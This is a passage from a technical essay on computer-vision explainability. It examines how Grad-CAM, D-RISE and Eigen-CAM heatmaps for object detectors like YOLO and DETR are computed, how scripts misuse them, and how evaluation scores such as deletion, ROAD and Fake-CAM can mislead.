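When the IoU drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the D-RISE similarity falls by 4%, while the pytorch-grad-cam match falls from 1.41 to 0. For a cup 60 pixels wide, a sideways shift of about one pixel is enough to cause that change in IoU. After a drop to 0, a heatmap method would assign great importance to whichever region it had just covered.

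A change of label has a similar effect. Suppose the original detection gives "cup" a probability of 1, and the detection compared with it shifts from 0.55 for "cup" and 0.45 for "bowl" to 0.45 and 0.55. The cosine similarity falls from 0.77 to 0.63, but the pytorch-grad-cam match drops to zero because the winning label has changed.

The threshold does protect against matching a detection to the wrong object. If box A disappears, D-RISE still gives a similarity score of 0.095 to box C around the other cup, assuming matching classes, an overlap with A of 0.1 and an objectness of 0.95. In a crowd, where a neighbour's box might overlap by 0.4, the score would be 0.38, and the heatmap would understate the loss of the original detection.

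Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it depends on the proportions of the class probabilities but not their size. This matters for newer detectors such as YOLOv8, which has no separate objectness score, so D-RISE would drop that factor. If a cup's score then fell from 0.9 to 0.3 while the only other class stayed at 0.02, the cosine similarity would remain above 0.99. The D-RISE score would therefore barely change in response to the loss of confidence, whereas the pytorch-grad-cam match score would fall by 0.6. Anyone using D-RISE on such a detector should probably also multiply by the class score.

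For gradient methods, OpenMMLab's tool treats the detector's own boxes as if human annotators had drawn them and backpropagates from the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Increasing a feature with a positive loss gradient would raise the error, the opposite of what a positive gradient means for a class score, and the code adds up the losses without changing the sign. Detection losses usually also include penalties for false boxes elsewhere in the image. For both reasons, red areas in such a map may not be evidence for the detection.

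### Why a competing box disappeared

Neither tracing nor rematching explains why the detector dropped box B. A heatmap for box A concerns only A's score of 0.9, but NMS discarded B because A scored higher than B and the two boxes overlapped by 0.7. Backpropagating from A's score minus B's could be used to study the ranking, but it would leave out the overlap.

Petsiuk and colleagues use D-RISE to explain objects that a detector missed, since it can make a heatmap for any box, including one that a person drew. In one example, the detector had not reported a backpack, but the heatmap highlighted its straps. For missed objects with heatmaps like this, they suggest that the network picked up useful features and the failure came later, for example in NMS. The heatmap alone cannot confirm that NMS removed the backpack, because a score just below the confidence threshold would also hide it. Checking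 the raw predictions would show which happened. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, instead use heatmaps to help NMS decide which boxes are duplicates.

### The YOLOv8 heatmap script

Many users copy a ready-made script, so they neither trace nor rematch a detection. One such script, for YOLOv8, circulates on Chinese-language programming sites and probably comes from the GitHub repository objectdetection_script. *YOLOv8 Explainer*, a software package for the same purpose, lists that repository among its references.

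The blog post *YOLO训练热力图可视化结果的代码* ("Code for visualising YOLO training heatmaps") reprints the script for YOLO11, a later model. Its author explains that some reviewers ask for heatmaps to show how well an algorithm detects. The script works as follows:

1. Run the detector and sort all raw predictions by their highest class score.
2. Go through the top 2%, stopping early at the first score below 0.2.
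3. Add up the class scores of these predictions and use the sum as the target.
4. Compute one heatmap for the whole image.
5. Run NMS and use the surviving boxes to rescale the heatmap and, optionally, to draw the boxes.

A 640×640-pixel image has 80×80 + 40×40 + 20×20 = 8,400 raw predictions, so the target can include up to 2% of them, or 168. An older tutorial, *热力图* ("Heatmap"), gives the total as 6,300, which is correct for a 640×480 image because the script does not pad it to a square. The 2% limit is then 126.

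The target therefore mixes all objects and classes in the photograph. It also includes duplicates, because it is computed before NMS removes them. In the kitchen example, the target is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4, and 0.8 of that comes from box B, which the detector never reports. The more duplicates an object has, the more scores it contributes. Since gradients add, the Grad-CAM map for the sum is the sum of the separate maps, before the method sets negative values to zero. If a region raises one object's score and lowers another's, its values in those maps can cancel.

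Duplicates can even influence the heatmap more than the final detections do. YOLOv8 converts each raw class score into a number s between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, whose slope is s(1 − s). The gradient of each score includes this slope as a factor, which is 0.09 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.21 for C. Other things being equal, the discarded box B would influence the heatmap almost twice as much as box A, and a detection with a score of 0.99 would have almost no influence.

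The script also has settings called "class", "box" and "all". In the YOLO11 version, "all" produces the same target as "class", because the code adds the box values only when the class condition fails. The "box" setting sums a box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. The sum rises when the box moves right, moves down or grows, so a hot region in the resulting map is hard to interpret.

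*热力图* makes a separate heatmap for each raw prediction, so each heatmap has a specific target. However, it does not use NMS, so boxes A and B would each get a heatmap. Its "all" setting combines the gradients of the class score and the four box values. The box values probably dominate, because they are in pixels and can reach the hundreds, while class scores run from 0 to 1.

*热力图* calls heatmaps an essential part of a paper, useful for showing that a change to the network works, and recommends trying several methods because their results differ. The YOLO11 version runs eight methods, including RandomCAM, which weights the channels randomly and can serve only as a control. Authors who try several methods and publish the best-looking map are selecting for plausibility. The YOLO11 post also says that brighter areas mean better detection, but a bright area in these maps could equally come from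 a large cluster of uncertain duplicate detections.

Heatmaps can disagree with detection accuracy. In *A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks* (2025), the heatmaps for coral made YOLOv8 look better after training on 25% of the data than on all of it, which contradicted the standard accuracy measures. The paper attributes this contradiction to Grad-CAM's limits with complex models like YOLO, but it also uses the same heatmaps to conclude that the detectors rely on spurious features. If the heatmaps are unreliable for the comparison, they are also weak evidence for that conclusion.

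The word "heatmap" adds to the confusion because Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLOv8, also uses it for a different feature in its software. That feature adds up the positions of tracked objects over a video. It shows where objects have been, not why the network detected them. *热力图* presents both kinds of heatmap on the same page.

### Rescaling heat inside the boxes

The script's last option, which is on in the YOLO11 version, rescales the heatmap inside each reported box to run from 0 to 1 and sets everything outside the boxes to zero. This option does the most to make the script's heatmaps look convincing. OpenMMLab's tool has a similar option, which is off by default.

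Suppose a detector found the sink mainly because of the tap, and the original heatmap shows this correctly. The numbers below are made up, with one value for the tap and three for the basin. The stretching applies to the whole box.

| Region | Original heat | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Tap, outside the box | 1.00 | 0 |
| Basin, left | 0.02 | 0 |
| Basin, middle | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Basin, right | 0.05 | 1 |

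In the original map, 0.10 of the total heat of 1.10 lies inside the box. This share, 9%, is the map's in-box energy, a common score for heatmaps. Rescaling raises it to 100%, as it would for any detector and any original map with some variation inside the box. Rescaling also forces the hottest point to lie inside a box, so neither result is evidence that the detector used the object.

Rescaling also removes differences between objects. A strongly marked cup and a barely marked one both end up with a bright red centre. Researchers who use this option should report it and calculate any localisation score from the original map.

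### Eigen-CAM and maps without a target

Some tools avoid the matching problem by leaving out the target altogether. Eigen-CAM, one of the eight methods in the script, arranges a layer's values in a table with one row per grid position and one column per channel. It then finds the combination of channels that accounts for most of the variation between positions, known as the first principal component. If uₖ is the weight of channel k in this combination, the heatmap is

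H(p) = Σₖ uₖ Aₖ(p).

Eigen-CAM's formula contains no score and no gradient, so the map is the same whether the user asks about the left cup, the right cup or the sink. *YOLOv8 Explainer* acknowledges that the method does not discriminate between classes, but adds that it "seems to give great results". Since the method uses no information about a particular detection, "great" can only describe how the maps look. Prominent objects often produce strong patterns in a detector's feature maps, so the heat tends to land on them.

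The hot area of a heatmap does not always fall inside the detector's boxes. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) shows a photograph of many bottles in which a YOLO version of Eigen-CAM marks almost the whole image as hot. The paper also counts hot pixels outside YOLO's boxes and reports an average of 30.5%. It treats this as about 30% of the explanation, but it describes dividing the count by all the pixels in the image. If that description is right, the share of the hot area outside the boxes is at least 30.5% and probably higher.

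The paper treats YOLO's boxes as the largest area that a good explanation should cover. The example of the sink and its tap shows why that standard is wrong for detectors in general. Eigen-CAM has a different problem, which is that heat on the tap or the basin would not show that the detector used that part to find the sink. The script's rescaling option makes this harder to notice because it gives each box its own neat patch of heat, even though only the positions of the boxes are specific to the detections.

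### How normalisation changes the reading

Rescaling affects how a heatmap is interpreted even when the software has traced the right box and retained the heat outside it. Kirchknopf and colleagues compared three ways of rescaling values to between 0 and 1: separately for each detection, jointly for all detections in an image, and jointly for all detections in a dataset. Joint scaling preserves differences in strength. For example, if one heatmap peaks at a raw value of 8 and another at 2, the second peaks at 0.25 after scaling.

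The clearest example from Kirchknopf and colleagues is a false detection in Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving images. The detector reported a truck where there was a red poster with a white block of text. With separate scaling, the objectness and class maps were both strongly hot, as if the detector were confident, but both faded with scaling across the dataset. Kirchknopf and colleagues conclude that the detector was unsure about the truck, and that the best scaling depends on the question. Separate scaling shows a single detection most distinctly, while comparing detections requires a common scale.

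However, the fading may add little information beyond the confidence score. If the method averages gradients in the usual way, the class map in this network is the class score at each position, as derived above. A doubtful truck would then have a faint map on a common scale because its score was low. This does not hold for targets taken after the S-shaped function, as in the YOLOv8 script, where the gradient shrinks again as the score approaches 1. A common scale could then make the detector's most certain detections look faint.

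### Detectors without non-maximum suppression

Detections are easy to trace in DETR because each one comes from a single object query. If the left cup's detection comes from query 17, the target for the heatmap is that query's cup score. DETR also produces attention maps, which show how heavily a query weights each image position.

YOLOv10, from 2024, also runs without NMS, because one part of the network is trained to produce a single box per object. YOLO26 does the same by default. The programmer still needs the index if the software has picked and sorted the best detections from a longer list. The YOLOv8 script would also need new settings, since 2% of YOLO26's 300 detections is only six. YOLO26's heads with and without NMS calculate their scores separately, so the same cup can have a different heatmap in each.

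Removing NMS also makes it easier to investigate why a competing box disappeared. In an NMS detector, box B still has a score of 0.8 when separate code deletes it. In DETR, the queries exchange information inside the network, and a duplicate should end up with a low score for "cup" and a high one for "no object". In principle, backpropagating from the duplicate's score therefore includes the effect of the competing queries.

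The experimenter still has to rematch detections whenever the image changes. Covering the handle of the left cup might cause query 17 to detect the right cup and another query to detect the left one. Following only query 17 would then suggest that the detector had lost the left cup, even though another query still detected it.

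## Scores for judging a heatmap, and what can distort them

A heatmap tied to the right detection can still be unfaithful, so researchers score heatmaps numerically. However, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, describes evaluation as a lasting source of disagreement. Most scores for detectors are either localisation scores, which compare the heatmap with a box or outline around the object, or perturbation scores, which measure how changing the image affects the detection.

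### Comparing the heat with a box or outline

The pointing game uses only the hottest point of each heatmap. If that point falls inside the object's annotated box or outline, it counts as a hit:

pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

Benchmarks usually compute this share for each class and then average over classes. If the hottest point lands on 9 of 10 cups and 1 of 2 sinks, the share across all 12 objects is 83%, but the class average is 70%.

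In-box energy, or the energy-based pointing game, uses the whole map:

in-box energy = (sum of H(p) inside the box) / (sum of H(p) over the whole image)

Large boxes collect a lot of heat simply by being large. *GeoSEAN* (Syukron, Ekaputra and Widhianingsih, 2026) therefore reports the attention density ratio, which is the share of heat inside a box divided by the share of the image the box covers. If 60% of the heat lies in a box that covers 25% of the image, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4, meaning the box holds 2.4 times as much heat as it would in a uniform map.

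Faint heat in the background can sharply lower in-box energy, the share of a heatmap's total heat that falls inside the object's box. If the box covers 1% of the image and has a heat of 1 throughout, and the rest of the image has a heat of 0.1, the in-box energy is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%. Subtracting 0.1 everywhere raises it to 100% without changing which regions are hottest. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case for a robot's gripper, where the hottest point of the D-RISE map was always inside the gripper's box but the box held only 1.1% of the heat.

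The third localisation score keeps only the heatmap values above a threshold, then computes the IoU between the resulting hot region and the object's mask. If the hot region has 3,000 pixels, the mask has 4,000 and they share 2,000, the IoU is 2,000 / 5,000 = 0.4. A lower threshold might enlarge the hot region to 6,000 pixels, of which 3,600 lie on the object, raising the IoU to 3,600 / 6,400 = 0.56 for the same heatmap. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a threshold by using pixel average precision, which combines the results for all thresholds. The "detectors" in that paper are classifiers that label a whole photograph as genuine or AI-generated.

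All these scores depend on the assumption that the detector uses only the object. *ODExAI*, a framework for evaluating detector heatmaps (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025), explicitly assumes that the marked region is critical to the model's decision. For the detector that finds sinks by their taps, a map with all its heat on the tap would get zero on all three scores.

### Removing and restoring pixels

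The deletion score tests the heatmap against the detector. The experimenter removes the hottest pixels first, runs the detector after each step and plots its score against the fraction of pixels removed. The area under this curve is the deletion score. With K equal steps and detector scores s₀, s₁, …, s_K, it is

deletion = (1/K) · (s₀/2 + s₁ + … + s_{K−1} + s_K/2)

Suppose the detector's score for the left cup falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the experimenter removes the image in quarters. The deletion score is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) ≈ 0.21. A lower deletion score is better, because removing the regions that matter should make the detector's score fall quickly.

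Insertion reverses deletion by starting from an empty image and restoring the hottest pixels first, so a higher insertion score is better. If the detector's score rises through 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, the insertion score is 0.25 × (0 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.45) = 0.56. Some benchmarks report insertion minus deletion, which Nguyen and colleagues call the over-all score. In this example it is 0.35.

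A related measure, the minimum subset, is the smallest share of pixels, removed hottest first, that changes the prediction. In the example, if the detector reports only boxes scoring above 0.25, it still reports the cup after the hottest quarter of the pixels is removed, but stops reporting it at some point during the removal of the next quarter.

The deletion score also depends on the detector's initial confidence. A cup detected with half the confidence at every step gets a deletion score of 0.11 instead of 0.21, although its heatmap ranks the pixels no better. Dividing each curve by its starting value removes this effect.

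Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels, while in-box energy depends on their heat values. Suppose three pixels inside a box have a heat of 1 and six outside have 0.5, so the in-box energy is 50%. Squaring every value raises it to 67%, but the pointing game and the deletion score do not change because the hottest point and the removal order stay the same. An author can therefore raise in-box energy just by sharpening the colour scale.

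Perturbation scores rest on the assumption that the detector's behaviour on a masked image is evidence of its behaviour on the original. But a kitchen photo with a blacked-out patch is unlike anything in the training data. If the detector's score for a cup in that photo falls, the patch may have hidden evidence the detector was using, or the detector may have responded poorly to an unfamiliar kind of image.

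### Which number the experimenter tracks

For a classifier, the score to follow during deletion is the probability of the original class. A detector has several candidate scores, and the table shows four of them for the left cup in the kitchen. The right cup, which scores 0.7, stays visible until the last step.

| Tracked number | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
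| Best "cup" score anywhere | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Left cup's class score | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| IoU with the original box | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Class score × IoU | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The heatmap and the detector are the same in every row. In the first row, a good map looks poor because the right cup keeps the class score high. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid this by tracking the D-RISE similarity, which accounts for the box's position.

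Andres and colleagues designed D-Deletion for scenes with several objects of one class. At each step it takes the highest confidence among boxes that have the original label and overlap the original box by more than a threshold γ. If no box qualifies, the value is zero:

D-Deletion = area under the curve of max { Oⱼ : Cⱼ = Cₜ and IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) > γ }

Here O is a box's confidence, C is its label and L is its position, while t denotes the original detection and j denotes each box in the altered image. With γ at 0.5, the left cup scores 0.21, as in the second row of the table. With γ at 0.7, the box at 50% removal no longer counts, and the score drops to 0.19. Andres and colleagues accept only detections with confidence above 0.7, which would reduce the cup's curve to 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 and its score to 0.11.

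The measure was tested on a YOLOv8 detector with seven overhead photographs of a table where a robot assembles battery kits. The test compared D-RISE with LIME and RISE, which do not single out a box. LIME hides segments of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. RISE hides random areas and measures how the class score changes.

| Method | Deletion, all objects | D-Deletion, all objects | Deletion, single batteries | D-Deletion, single batteries |
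|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.084 | 0.755 | 0.281 |
| RISE | 0.286 | 0.147 | 0.766 | 0.436 |
| D-RISE | 0.245 | 0.034 | 0.621 | 0.031 |

Averaged over the object types, LIME scores best on ordinary deletion, which checks only the predicted class, and D-RISE scores best on D-Deletion, which also checks the position. The two measures differ most for single batteries, because several of them lie on the table at once. With D-RISE's map for a battery, the prediction changed after 36% of the pixels were removed under ordinary deletion, but after only 2.8% under D-Deletion.

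Seven photographs is a small sample. D-RISE also has a built-in advantage on D-Deletion, because its matching rule is very nearly what D-Deletion measures. Score-CAM has a similar advantage on average drop.

The requirement on position also matters when an image contains only one object of a class. In a second dataset, each image contained at most one gripper, yet the D-RISE maps for grippers scored 0.278 on deletion and 0.006 on D-Deletion. The first score is more than forty times the second, although Andres and colleagues call the differences in this dataset minor. Deletion, which checks only the class, can exceed D-Deletion only if the detector kept reporting a gripper in the wrong place or with a very different box. The masking itself may have caused these false detections.

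### Fill value and step size

Removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can determine whether a heatmap appears to work at all. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* demonstrates this for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The study measured deletion scores with several replacement values, including black and white values outside the range of the test scans. It also tested attention masking, which leaves a patch of the image out of the transformer's calculations instead of replacing its pixels.

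| Removal order | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, Grad-CAM beats a random order by only 0.008, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead is 0.176. Grad-CAM's score barely changes across the columns, but the random score varies a great deal. The extreme black patches probably disrupt the network wherever they are, so their order hardly matters.

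The ranking of the top two methods changes with the fill, a result emphasized in the study, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the changes could be noise. The changing gap to the random order is much stronger evidence that the fill affects the scores. Grad-CAM scores better than HiResCAM with every fill, though with black the difference is within the error. The proof that HiResCAM is exact does not cover a transformer like this one, and the comparison uses only one classifier, which has an accuracy of 57%.

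Convolutional detectors such as YOLOv8 have no direct equivalent of attention masking, so experimenters have to replace the pixels with something else. Kuturin and colleagues found that, on an early version of their classifier, switching from blur to the average colour changed whether heatmaps from one group of methods did better or worse than a random order.

Step size limits how low the deletion score can go, even for a perfect heatmap. If removing the hottest 5% of pixels takes the detector's score from 0.9 to zero, the deletion score is 0.02 when measured in steps of 5% but 0.11 in steps of 25%, because the formula uses a straight line from 0.9 down to the first measurement. Deletion scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same step size.

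Some experimenters also score only the early removals. The MRI study reports the area over the first 30% of removals, which depends on the hottest regions and on less damaged images. On that measure, Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117, although the two had tied over the full curve, and the intervals again overlap.

### Unnatural images, ROAR and ROAD

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are removed is due to the network not having been trained on such images. Their classifier got 76.68% of normal ImageNet pictures right, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and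 more than four fifths of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on altered pictures.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the hottest pixels in all of them with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
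4. Repeat for other shares, with five training runs each.

Removing the features that a good heatmap ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, removing the uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell anyway, so the ordinary test would have rewarded a completely wrong ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) were gone.

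On real photographs, the basic gradient methods they tested did no better than a random order. Grad-CAM was not among them.

Retraining has a serious drawback for testing faithfulness, because the new network is not the one the heatmap explains. Suppose a detector relies on taps to find sinks, and a faithful heatmap marks the taps. A new detector trained on images with every tap removed can learn to recognise the basin instead. Its accuracy might hardly fall, and ROAR would then score the faithful heatmap as poor.

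Another flaw is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a classifier only on the black-and-white masks from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures. The leak would probably be worse for a detector, since a cup-shaped grey patch shows a retrained detector both what was there and where to draw the box.

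Rong and colleagues therefore fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. They add a little noise to hide the pattern this leaves. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all of them together. They call the test ROAD, for "remove and debias", and it needs no retraining.

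To check whether this helped, they ranked eight heatmap methods twice, removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. A sound test should give similar rankings both times. With a fixed fill and no retraining, the rank correlation between the two was 0.01, which is virtually no agreement. With the new fill it was 0.58. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely (0.84 for one order and 0.94 for the other), which supports skipping retraining. A ROAD evaluation took 33 seconds on their equipment, while a ROAR evaluation took more than an hour.

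Blurring a heatmap can improve its score even under ROAD. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that Gaussian blur improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, all with classifiers.

The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph show nearly the same thing, so deleting scattered pixels removes little information, whereas deleting a solid block can remove a whole beak or wing. In a test on bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image using random masks, which contained no information about any network, and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy was 71% when they removed single pixels and 28% when they removed one rectangle.

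A Grad-CAM map is an enlarged coarse grid, so removing its hottest pixels cuts out solid patches. Part of any advantage it shows over the grainier maps from methods that score individual pixels could come from the shape of those patches. The extra blurring had no clear effect for Grad-CAM, perhaps because its maps are already smooth.

### Fake heatmaps with excellent scores

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fake-CAM, a heatmap that explains nothing. It gives every pixel the value 1 except the top-left one, which gets 0. Multiplying an image by this map leaves the image almost unchanged, so the classifier's score hardly drops. The table shows the paper's results for VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, in percent. Average increase is the share of pictures whose score rises after the multiplication, and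 higher is better.

| Map | Average drop | Average increase | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.5 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 19.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.9 | 20.1 | 8.8 | 36.6 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1 | 24.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 |

Fake-CAM easily wins on average drop and average increase. It even beats Grad-CAM on insertion, although nearly all its pixels are tied and their order depends on how the software breaks ties, so an insertion score on its own is weak evidence. Fake-CAM does score worse than Grad-CAM on deletion and on the difference between insertion and deletion, which is 2.8 points for Fake-CAM and 8.4 for Grad-CAM.

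Poppi and colleagues proposed a score, ADCC, to rule out such maps. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three terms: one minus the average drop, one minus the map's average heat, and a coherency term that measures how little the heatmap changes when the method runs again on the masked image. A harmonic mean is close to zero whenever one of its terms is. Fake-CAM has an average heat of almost 1, so its ADCC is practically zero.

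A slightly different fake map, HalfCAM, gets around this. It assigns 0.5 to every pixel except one at 0 and one at 1, so it only dims the picture. If the dimmed picture loses 20% of its score and the map stays the same on the second run, ADCC is 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.8) = 0.71, compared with the 0.54 that Poppi and colleagues report for real Grad-CAM maps on VGG-16. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tested HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four classifiers. Its ADCC was about as good as that of genuine methods, but its ROAD score was low.

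Domeniconi and colleagues then built a test where the right answer is known. They placed small geometric shapes on busy backgrounds taken from *Where's Waldo?* pictures and trained classifiers to name the shape. The classifiers were right about 99% of the time, and the background could not help them because all classes had the same kinds of background. Comparing the heatmap with the object's outline is therefore much easier to defend here than in a kitchen photograph, where context can help. Even so, a network might tell a triangle from a circle by one corner, and a faithful map would then miss most of the outline.

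They computed how well each score tracked the match between heatmap and outline across ten methods. Average drop did worst. Their own score, ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of average drop, did best on the shapes. On a second artificial dataset, ARCC and plain ROAD did about equally well.

### Chance baselines and trivial controls

Even a uniform heatmap can have a high in-box energy if the box fills most of the image. *MalariAI* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) applied Grad-CAM++ to a classifier of cropped blood cells. At the usual layer, 83.43% of the heat fell inside the cell's box, but the box filled 83.40% of the crop, so the heatmaps were no better than chance. That layer has only about 2×2 positions for such a small crop, which is too coarse to separate the cell from its narrow margin.

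At an earlier layer with 4×4 positions, the in-box energy was 88.31%, compared with 83.46% expected by chance. The difference is statistically clear over 326 cells but small, and Apurba and colleagues picked that layer because it scored best among those they tried.

Syukron and colleagues divide the score by the box's share of the image, which makes such results easier to read. The two layers give ratios of 1.00 and 1.06. But the highest possible ratio depends on the size of the box. It is about 1.2 for a box that covers 83% of a crop and 100 for one that covers 1% of a photograph, so averages over objects of very different sizes will mostly reflect the small ones.

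A uniform map is also a weak baseline. Photographers tend to put objects near the middle of the frame, and objects have more edges than walls or sky, so a heatmap can beat a uniform map just by marking the centre or the edges. Kuturin and colleagues therefore compare heatmaps with three maps made without the classifier: random noise, a blob in the centre and the edges in the image. They used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region. The last column gives the drop in the classifier's raw score as hot regions are removed, minus the drop for the random map.

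| Map | Pointing game | Extra drop over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.075 | – |
| Centred blob | 0.560 | +0.037 |
| Edges | 0.650 | +0.015 |
| Covering patches one by one | 0.605 | +0.176 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.205 | −0.002 |

The edge map has the best pointing score among methods that produced a usable map for every photograph. Its extra drop is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as are those of the centred blob and Grad-CAM++. So a high pointing score can come entirely from how people compose pictures. The success of patch covering also calls for some caution, because both the method and the test replaced regions with blur.

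They accept a heatmap only if it beats the best trivial control by a margin whose confidence interval excludes zero. The outcome also depends on the classifier. An early version of the classifier labelled 96 of 100 altered photographs as genuine, and no method beat the random map on it. When the score is already close to its minimum, removing evidence can't lower it much. The same problem would affect heatmaps for weak detections and for objects that a detector missed.

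Excluding failed heatmaps can inflate a method's score. In Kuturin and colleagues' test, RISE had a pointing score of 0.800, but that score covers only the 5 of its 200 maps that contained any positive heat. Andres and colleagues report an average in-box energy of 98% for a method that slides a small window over the image, but the average excludes large objects such as people, for which the method produced no explanation. Counting each failure as zero would give a fairer comparison.

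For a detector, a blob in the middle of the predicted box would be a better control than one in the middle of the photograph, which is too weak because the detector has already located the object. The box-centred blob would score a hit in the pointing game almost every time. It would also often do well on deletion, since covering an object usually removes its detection, as with the seals that Zhou and colleagues masked. A heatmap adds information beyond the box only if its deletion score is better than the blob's.

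## D-RISE and the test with planted markers

In 2020, Petsiuk and colleagues published the first major comparison that scored Grad-CAM on individual detections. Their own method, D-RISE, uses the random masking described earlier instead of gradients.

### Thousands of random masks

To explain the left cup in the kitchen, D-RISE works as follows:

1. Make 5,000 masks. Each starts as a 16×16 grid whose cells are on or off with equal probability. Enlarge the grid with smooth edges and shift it by a random amount, so that the cell borders fall in different places.
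2. Multiply the photograph by each mask, which darkens about half of it, and run the detector on the result.
3. In each masked photograph, find the raw prediction most similar to the original detection in position, class and objectness. That similarity is the mask's weight, wᵢ.
4. Add up the weighted masks: H(p) = Σᵢ wᵢ Mᵢ(p).

Pixels that tend to be visible when the cup is still detected end up hot in the heatmap. The same 5,000 runs can be used for every detection in the photograph, because only the last two steps depend on the target. Even so, Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, whereas Kirchknopf and colleagues made a Grad-CAM explanation in about half a second. However, D-RISE doesn't need access to the inside of the network.

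The maps have a speckled background because 5,000 masks are a tiny sample of all possible masks, and some irrelevant pixels are visible by chance in the high-scoring runs. This random error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so using a tenth as many makes the speckle about three times as strong. Petsiuk and colleagues saw more speckle with a finer 30×30 grid, which needs more masks for an equally good estimate.

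The background also has heat everywhere. Suppose masks have an average weight of 0.6 when they show an important pixel and 0.2 when they hide it, but 0.4 whether they show or hide an irrelevant pixel. Each pixel is visible in half the masks, so the important one gets an average heat of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the irrelevant one 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the important pixels were exactly those in a box covering 5% of the image, the box would still hold only about 7% of the heat.

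This probably explains an odd result in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024). For 1,000 DETR detections, the hottest point fell inside the annotated box in 88.9% of D-RISE maps and 32.1% of Grad-CAM maps. Yet in-box energy was lower for D-RISE (13.0%) than for Grad-CAM (19.4%).

### The scores on YOLOv3

Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE with Grad-CAM and with plain gradients, which trace the class score back to individual pixels. They used all of YOLOv3's detections on the 2017 COCO validation images.

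| Method | Pointing game, box | Pointing game, outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

Grad-CAM did worse than plain gradients on every score. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute this to the design of YOLOv3, which reduces Grad-CAM's map to the class-level heatmap derived earlier. In a crowd, the heatmap's hottest point can easily lie on the wrong person, and deleting that point has little effect on the detection being explained.

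D-RISE's lead over plain gradients is large on insertion but only 0.002 on deletion. Even the large lead should count for less, because Petsiuk and colleagues measured both deletion and insertion with the D-RISE similarity, which D-RISE also uses to weight its masks. That similarity depends partly on the box's position, while the two gradient methods were used to explain only the class score.

Sharing the measure doesn't guarantee a better score, though. Yamauchi and colleagues also scored heatmaps with this similarity, leaving out objectness, on 1,000 detections for each detector and dataset pair. Each table cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

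| Detector and dataset | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
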